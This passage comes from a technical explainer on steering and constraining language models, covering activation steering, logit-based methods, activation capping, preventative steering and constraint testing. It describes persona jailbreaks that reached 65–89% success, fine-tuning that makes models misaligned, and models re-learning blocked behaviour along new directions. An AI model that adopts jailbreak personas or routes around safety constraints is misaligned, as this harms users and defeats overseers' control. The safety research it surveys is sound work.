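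Their practical method, prefix steering, adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. They tested it on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment and politeness, and giving the final answer to a maths problem in a box or as plain text.

The short interventions often kept much of the control that steering at every token gives, and they reduced accuracy on general knowledge or maths questions less. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered the model only at the last token of a request for instructions to make a drug. The model then wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

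Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers. Steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Models already tend to box mathematical answers, so only the plain-text instruction has to change their usual behavior. Steering may therefore be most useful where a prompt has to make a model depart from what it usually does.

The advantage over full steering may come partly from a coarse search over steering strengths. For the ordinary additive vectors, Zhu and Zhu tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and the best strength for steering at every token could lie between two of these. A second steering method, tested with more finely spaced settings, gave similar results overall.

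It is also unclear how the effect lasts. The early change might persist in the activations that later positions attend to, or it might act through the text, mainly by changing which token the model writes early on. For example, once the model has written "Sorry", that token alone makes a refusal likely.

### Changing the output scores

A developer can also steer a model after it has scored every possible next token. An, Park and colleagues (2026) do this in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, using word statistics and no further training. Their method, SWAI, starts from texts that people have labelled, for example by reading level. It computes how much more common each token is at one level than at the others, and gives less weight to differences based on few occurrences.

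At each step, SWAI takes the tokens that already have a high probability, picks those most typical of the target level, and adds a constant to their scores. In the earlier example, "!", "." and " for" had scores of 2, 1 and 0. Adding 1.5 to the score of "." raises its probability from 0.24 to 0.59.

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote texts at the correct reading level, out of three, 84.5% of the time with SWAI and 37.1% with prompting. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% and 56.7%. SWAI was also more accurate than prompting on toxicity, though an older method that uses additional trained models had a slightly better balance of misses and false alarms.

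These were base models without instruction tuning, which follow prompts poorly, so the large gaps are weak evidence about prompting in the models people normally use. The main comparisons also include no activation steering. The results do show that a table of token statistics may be enough to control a style visible in word choice. The table gives each token the same score in every context, so it can make a text simpler but could hardly make a model refuse harmful requests while still answering similar harmless ones.

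### Why a strong push fails

Very strong steering tends to produce repetition or nonsense because it pushes activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle in training. Even a moderate push can leave this region if it is curved, like the circle on which some models place the days of the week. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and the other days at equal distances around it, which puts Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). There are two ways to move an activation from Monday to Thursday. Straight steering uses

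$$h(t) = (1-t)\,h_{\text{Mon}} + t\,h_{\text{Thu}}$$

where $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Manifold steering interpolates the position along the curve instead:

$$h(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_{\text{Mon}} + t\,u_{\text{Thu}}\big)$$

Here $u$ is a day's position along the circle, and $s$ converts that position into an activation.

Suppose each day's score is five times the dot product of the activation with that day's point, and an unrelated word always scores 2. The table gives the highest-scoring day at each stage (all numbers are invented).

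| Share of the way | Straight path: distance from centre | Straight path: best day | Along the curve: best day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Monday, 5.0 | Monday, 5.0 |
| 1/3 | 0.39 | Monday, 1.8 | Tuesday, 5.0 |
| 1/2 | 0.22 | Tuesday and Wednesday, 1.0 | Tuesday and Wednesday, 4.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.39 | Thursday, 1.8 | Wednesday, 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | Thursday, 5.0 | Thursday, 5.0 |

The days follow in order along the curve. The straight path passes close to the centre, where no day has a high score, so the unrelated word scores highest at all three intermediate stages.

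A fixed vector can also fail when the starting point changes. The vector from Monday to Thursday represents "three days later", so adding it to Tuesday should give Friday. Instead, it gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and nearer to Thursday than to Friday.

### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along curved and straight paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations for each answer. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then replaced the model's activation with points along either the curve or a straight line.

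Steering along the curve moved probability from one day to the next in order, while steering along the straight path made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the same work, gives an example in which the straight path from Monday to Friday makes the model favour words that aren't days.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured this by adding up how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention. A lower total is better.

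| Task | Along the curve | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

A path built from normal activations might be expected to give normal outputs, so the researchers also chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. They did not require the search to follow the curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² was 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for a straight line.

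The method also worked on a two-dimensional surface. After the model learned from its prompt that arbitrary words occupied the squares of a grid, steering could change a word's row while leaving its column almost unchanged, or vice versa.

Wurgaft and colleagues then trained a small video model on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to leave a valley. The model predicts the next image from the current image and an action. Steering along the curve of car positions made the car move smoothly up the hill in the generated images. When they steered along the straight path, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

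They also report that distances along the curve of activations correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's output probabilities, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.06. But for this model they calculated the output probabilities from the same activations, which guarantees part of the high correlation, so the images are better evidence.

Both paths end at the same point, so following the curve doesn't help someone who only wants the answer to be "Thursday". It helps with the intermediate values, which matter when a developer wants to adjust something gradually. The experiments used concepts with a known order, which the model named in a single token. Nobody knows whether sycophancy or refusal has a curve like this, and fitting one would be much harder without a list of its stages. The study also doesn't compare manifold steering with prompting.

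### Side effects

AxBench grades only two kinds of damage, to fluency and to relevance. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, cover more with SteerScope, an evaluation suite they released in October 2026. It has 15 metrics in seven groups:

- how clearly the answer expresses the target concept
- fluency
- general abilities, including language understanding, knowledge, maths and following instructions
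- safety and reliability, including jailbreaks, refusals, social bias and truthfulness
- how well the effect carries over to other languages
- how many training examples the method needs
- how much the result depends on which examples it gets

The study tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each method with an adjustable strength, it plotted the expression of the concept against the average of eleven kinds of damage, each rescaled to a common range.

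Concept expression and damage generally rose together. All-layer PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average damage of 0.11 and 0.12. No activation method, including those that beat prompting on AxBench, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting on either model without also doing more damage.

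Several steering methods reached a level of concept expression that the prompts did not, so this evidence doesn't show that prompting is better overall. A developer who needs that level may accept the damage. Steering also has a strength that can be set to any value, which a prompt lacks. The single damage score weights every metric equally, and the methods ranked differently on different metrics.

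Methods that learned their changes through training generally had a better balance than simple averages of activations. But PSR and several other trained methods needed more examples, while the mean difference had a smaller effect and kept much of it with only a few examples.

Weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't meant to affect. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, these gains disappeared or turned into losses. The effects of random disturbance would not depend on the direction's sign, so the concept's direction probably overlaps with directions that matter for other tasks.

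### The same vector on different inputs

A vector computed from one set of prompts may behave differently on others. Yang and colleagues checked this by training each method in English and testing it on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for 50 concepts on the smaller model. Gains and losses are relative to the unsteered model in the same language, and the last column is the share of the overall AxBench-style improvement that remained in the other languages.

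| Method | Concept gain, English / other | Relevance loss, English / other | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 98% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 57% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 46% |
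| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 43% |

HyperSteer and FLAS use an additional network to generate the activation changes from a description of the concept. FLAS lost more than half of its effect outside English. With the mean difference, the model expressed the concept as strongly in other languages as in English, but its answers were much less relevant. Measuring only how often the concept appeared would not have shown this loss of relevance.

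The first two rows also show how much the results depend on the prompt. For the better prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, wrote a short text for each concept. The other prompt, a fixed template, did only about as well as HyperSteer in English on the two measures shown, though it produced more fluent answers. Part of prompting's lead over steering therefore comes from using a capable model to write the prompts.

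Results also vary between prompts in the same language, as in Braun's experiments, and an average over 50 concepts can hide the failures. A developer who uses a vector to prevent a harmful behaviour needs to know which prompts it fails on.

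## Constraining internal computation

A basic steering vector pushes a model toward a behaviour by the same amount whatever the activations already are. A constraint instead limits the values the activations can take, or what the model can learn in training. A program can enforce such a limit exactly, but a limit on one part of a computation leaves the rest unconstrained, so a constraint is not necessarily safer than steering.

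### Removal, clamping and capping

Let $v$ be a direction of length one. The dot product $v\cdot h$ is the projection of the activation $h$ onto that direction, or how far $h$ extends along it. Removal sets the projection to zero:

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

Clamping sets it to a chosen value $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - v\cdot h)\,v$$

Capping lowers it to $c$ only if it is higher:

$$h' = h - \max(0,\ v\cdot h - c)\,v$$

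The table shows these operations applied to two activations, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 2$. It also shows ordinary steering, which here subtracts $3v$.

| Operation | Result for (7, 1) | Projection (was 5) | Result for (3, −1) | Projection (was 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | (5.2, −1.4) | 2 | (1.2, −3.4) | −2 |
| Removal | (4, −3) | 0 | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 |
| Clamping | (5.2, −1.4) | 2 | (3.6, −0.2) | 2 |
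| Capping | (5.2, −1.4) | 2 | (3, −1) | 1 |

Steering, clamping and capping all change the first activation in the same way. On the second activation, steering overshoots, clamping strengthens a concept that was weak, and capping does not change it. Stolfo and colleagues effectively used clamping when they adjusted the strength of their instruction vectors to reach a target projection.

None of these operations changes the part of the activation perpendicular to $v$. In every row, the projection onto the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 5 for the first activation and 3 for the second.

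### The Assistant Axis

Companies train chat models to play a helpful Assistant, but the models can also play other characters. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safety training, assign the model a character who would comply with a harmful request. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the model's average activation when it answers as the Assistant, minus the average over the roles it fully played.

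This axis points toward the Assistant, so the limit has to be a floor $\tau$ instead of a ceiling:

$$h' = h - \min(v\cdot h - \tau,\ 0)\,v$$

This is the capping formula with the direction reversed. If the floor is 2, a projection of 1 rises to 2 and a projection of 5 stays the same.

The researchers collected the projections of 912,000 answers and tried four percentiles as the floor. The 25th, which is close to the Assistant's average projection, best balanced safety and ability. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and settled on 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

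They tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that combined a jailbreak character with a harmful question. Without the cap, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. In one conversation, Qwen had to play a broker of insider information. With the cap, it still took the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

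After a 60% reduction from that range, 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks would still get harmful answers, even though every capped projection was at or above the floor. The researchers also appear to have chosen the layers and the floor using results from these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

A floor set in English doesn't suit other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed a separate axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. The cosine similarity to the English axis was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886, so noise alone can't explain the Swahili figure. In all 30 other languages, the model's usual state was below the English floor, so the cap would alter ordinary answers too.

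The effect on behaviour may be modest. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant in nine languages, using each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English axis did.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

A cap must be applied every time the model runs. Other methods act during training, so the finished model needs no intervention. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed one such method, preventative steering, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). While the model trains on data that shows an unwanted trait, a program adds the steering vector for that trait to the model's activations. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less toward it. The developer removes the vector after training.

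*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on malicious advice. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to new questions for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 after fine-tuning with the vector (preventative steering). A random vector of the same length barely helped, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. With milder training data, preventative steering reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

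Preventative steering also blocked harmless learning. In one version of the data, every answer was in capital letters, a habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. After ordinary fine-tuning, 99.4% of the output was in capitals, compared with 50.8% after preventative steering. Stronger vectors prevented nearly all of the evil behaviour but also blocked the capitals. On the same model, the method reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

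Preventative steering can still reduce accuracy less than steering the finished model does. In *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 new facts, which also made it more likely to hallucinate. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 93% accuracy on the new facts. At steering strengths that returned hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering after training.

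Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that refusals changed a lot while general knowledge scores barely moved. In Qwen2.5 7B, the hallucination vector reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, yet the hallucination score was still 77.3. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, so the vector may mostly have undone that damage. The sycophancy vector had small effects, and their direction varied across safety benchmarks. Each result comes from a single training run.

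### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers instead choose directions that represent an unwanted concept and remove them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The model then has to learn the task without them.

One test case is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The table counts misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent ones. The last column gives the model's score on the training task, writing insecure code, so a high score means that the model learned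 the task. That score was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions of greatest variation | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method, changes the weight updates rather than the activations. They fine-tune the model normally and find the strongest pattern in how the weights changed, which they expect to be the misaligned persona. They then restart fine-tuning and subtract that pattern from every update. The model keeps whatever it already represented along the pattern's directions but can't learn to rely on them more.

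CAFT worked less well in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which tested it against the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. CAFT reduced these biases only modestly, and substantial bias remained in every model.

A softer alternative penalizes the model for crossing a limit. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compare the strength $z_k$ of each selected autoencoder feature with its strength in a frozen copy of the original model. For features that rise with misalignment, they add this penalty to the loss:

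$$\lambda \sum_k \max\left(0,\ z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2$$

The penalty is zero until a feature exceeds its original strength, so it acts as a soft limit on the feature's strength. Across six kinds of harmful training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%.

### Layers of named concepts

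A developer can also build the limit into the architecture. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a design in which each neuron in one layer represents a named concept, and a final linear layer computes the output from those neurons. People can then see and change how much each concept contributes to the output.

No fixed list of concepts covers everything that text can express. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore add a channel for the remainder in Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. In simplified form, the score of token $t$ is

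$$s_t = \sum_i c_i\,(e_i\cdot u_t) + r\cdot u_t$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, $e_i$ is its vector, $r$ is the remainder and $u_t$ is the token's output vector. Suppose that "cooking" adds 2 to the score of " oven", other concepts add 1 and the remainder adds 0.5. Switching off "cooking" reduces the score from 3.5 to exactly 1.5.

Madsen and colleagues built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, then trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. The developer reports that the model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It also reports that, in experiments at different scales, the penalty from the concept layer did not grow with model size, and larger models relied more on the named concepts and less on the remainder.

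The concept list is a second fixed vocabulary, about a sixth the size of a large token vocabulary, but many concepts can be active at once, each with a continuous strength. Even with one concept switched off, a related concept, such as "baking", or the remainder can still raise the score of " oven". The concept layer comes after the transformer's other layers, so it limits what reaches the output but not what those layers compute.

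### Masking tokens

Constrained decoding places the limit on the output tokens. Given a grammar, such as the rules of JSON, a program works out which tokens can legally come next and gives all others a probability of zero. If $A$ is the set of legal tokens and $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the new probability of each legal token as

$$q(t) = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{w\in A} e^{s_w}}$$

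If the program applies the grammar correctly, every finished text is valid JSON. No steering vector or single neuron in the earlier formatting tests was this reliable. But *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only what the program can emit. The text may never end, and valid JSON can still list the wrong temperature.

Masking can even change which answer the model gives. Suppose that only "yes." and "no." are legal. The model starts with "yes" 60% of the time but follows it with a full stop in only a tenth of those cases, because it usually continues with "yes, but". It starts with "no" 40% of the time and adds a full stop in nine tenths of those cases. (These numbers are invented.)

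| Answer | Without a mask | Share of legal answers | With a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes." | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | 14% | 60% |
| "no." | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% | 86% | 40% |

Both first words are legal, so the mask doesn't affect the first choice. The mask then forces a full stop, which turns a qualified yes into a plain one. *GrammarRL* (2026) treats the distribution in the third column as the ideal. Reaching it requires knowing how likely each first word is to lead to a legal ending, which the mask doesn't account for.

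The mask also does not change the activations at that step. If a program forbids the token " rabbit", the model can still plan a line about a rabbit and write "bunny".

### What each limit guarantees

| Constraint | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, clamping or capping | The value or range of the projection where the program acts | Other directions and later layers |
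| Preventative steering | Nothing about the finished model's activations | Whether the model learns the trait anyway |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | The projection is zero at the edited layers during training | How the finished model uses that direction |
| Layer of named concepts | A concept that is switched off adds nothing directly to any token's score | Related concepts and the remainder |
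| Constrained decoding | Every finished text fits the grammar | The content, and the computation behind it |

A limit on a direction doesn't guarantee anything about the output, partly because a model can encode the same information elsewhere. Grant and colleagues showed that this happens easily in training. At every layer, they removed the part of the training signal that lay along the "evil" vector, but after one pass through the data, the model's evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 without the removal.

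Longer training gives the model more opportunity to learn the blocked behaviour in another way. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also blocked a direction they had found from labelled answers. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two, close to the 4.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that the model encoded the persona along new directions. Misalignment also returned under Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty with longer training, and their evidence suggests that it moved to other features or layers.

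The same problem may affect limits on a finished model. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), clamping four features to zero in the finished model left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, while clamping them during further training reduced it to 0%. The paper attributes the 88% to other circuits that compensate. But amplifying the four features also had no significant effect, so they may not have controlled the behaviour in the finished model.

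Later layers can also rebuild what a program removes. Suppose the program sets the projection to zero at one layer. If a neuron in the next layer has an activation of 2, and its output vector has a projection of 1.5, the neuron raises the projection to 3. It can compute its activation from the perpendicular part of the stream, which removal doesn't change. Attention heads can also bring the information back from positions that the program did not edit. This may be why Lu and colleagues had to apply their cap at several layers.

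The direction may also fail to capture the concept. If the concept's true direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.378 to $v$, like the Swahili and English axes, removing $v$ leaves 93% of the concept's length. If the concept lies on a curve, no single direction captures it. The earlier example placed the weekdays around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Removing the horizontal direction leaves only the vertical coordinates, which from Monday to Sunday are 0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78, so all seven days are still distinct. Lu and colleagues say their assumption of a straight Assistant direction is probably flawed.

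### Testing a constraint

A proof that a constraint prevents a behaviour would have to cover every input the model could receive. None of these studies includes such a proof, so the evidence that a constraint works is experimental. Checking that the projection stays within its limit shows only that the program applies the constraint correctly.

Researchers first need evidence that the direction controls the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept a feature only if steering with it could make the original model misaligned and steering the other way could repair the misaligned model. They chose the features on one set of prompts and measured the results on another.

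The next test is to remove the direction everywhere. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a careful version of this test for capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer. The researchers remove the direction at three points in every layer, so no layer can restore it. They compare results only on questions that the model first answers correctly both with and without the removal. As a control, they also remove a direction that failed their earlier checks. If that changed the behaviour too, the cause would be general disturbance rather than the loss of a specific mechanism.

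Removing a direction everywhere leaves the other directions, which may still encode the property, so researchers should train new probes on the constrained model. The old probe will find nothing if it reads only the removed direction. If a new probe, linear or not, recovers the property, the information is still available to the model. If the new probe fails, that is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a better probe might succeed.

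The constraint also has to work after longer training, in other languages and against prompts from attackers who know about it. GRASP held up under longer training, with no misaligned answers after two or three passes through the data. But the 800 answers came from only eight questions, so the result may not extend to other questions.

Finally, a behaviour can disappear because the model stops answering. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on bad medical advice, then removed a direction from the finished model's activations. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 2.7% to 0.3%, but the model refused 65 of 800 prompts and engaged with only a third of the medical questions.
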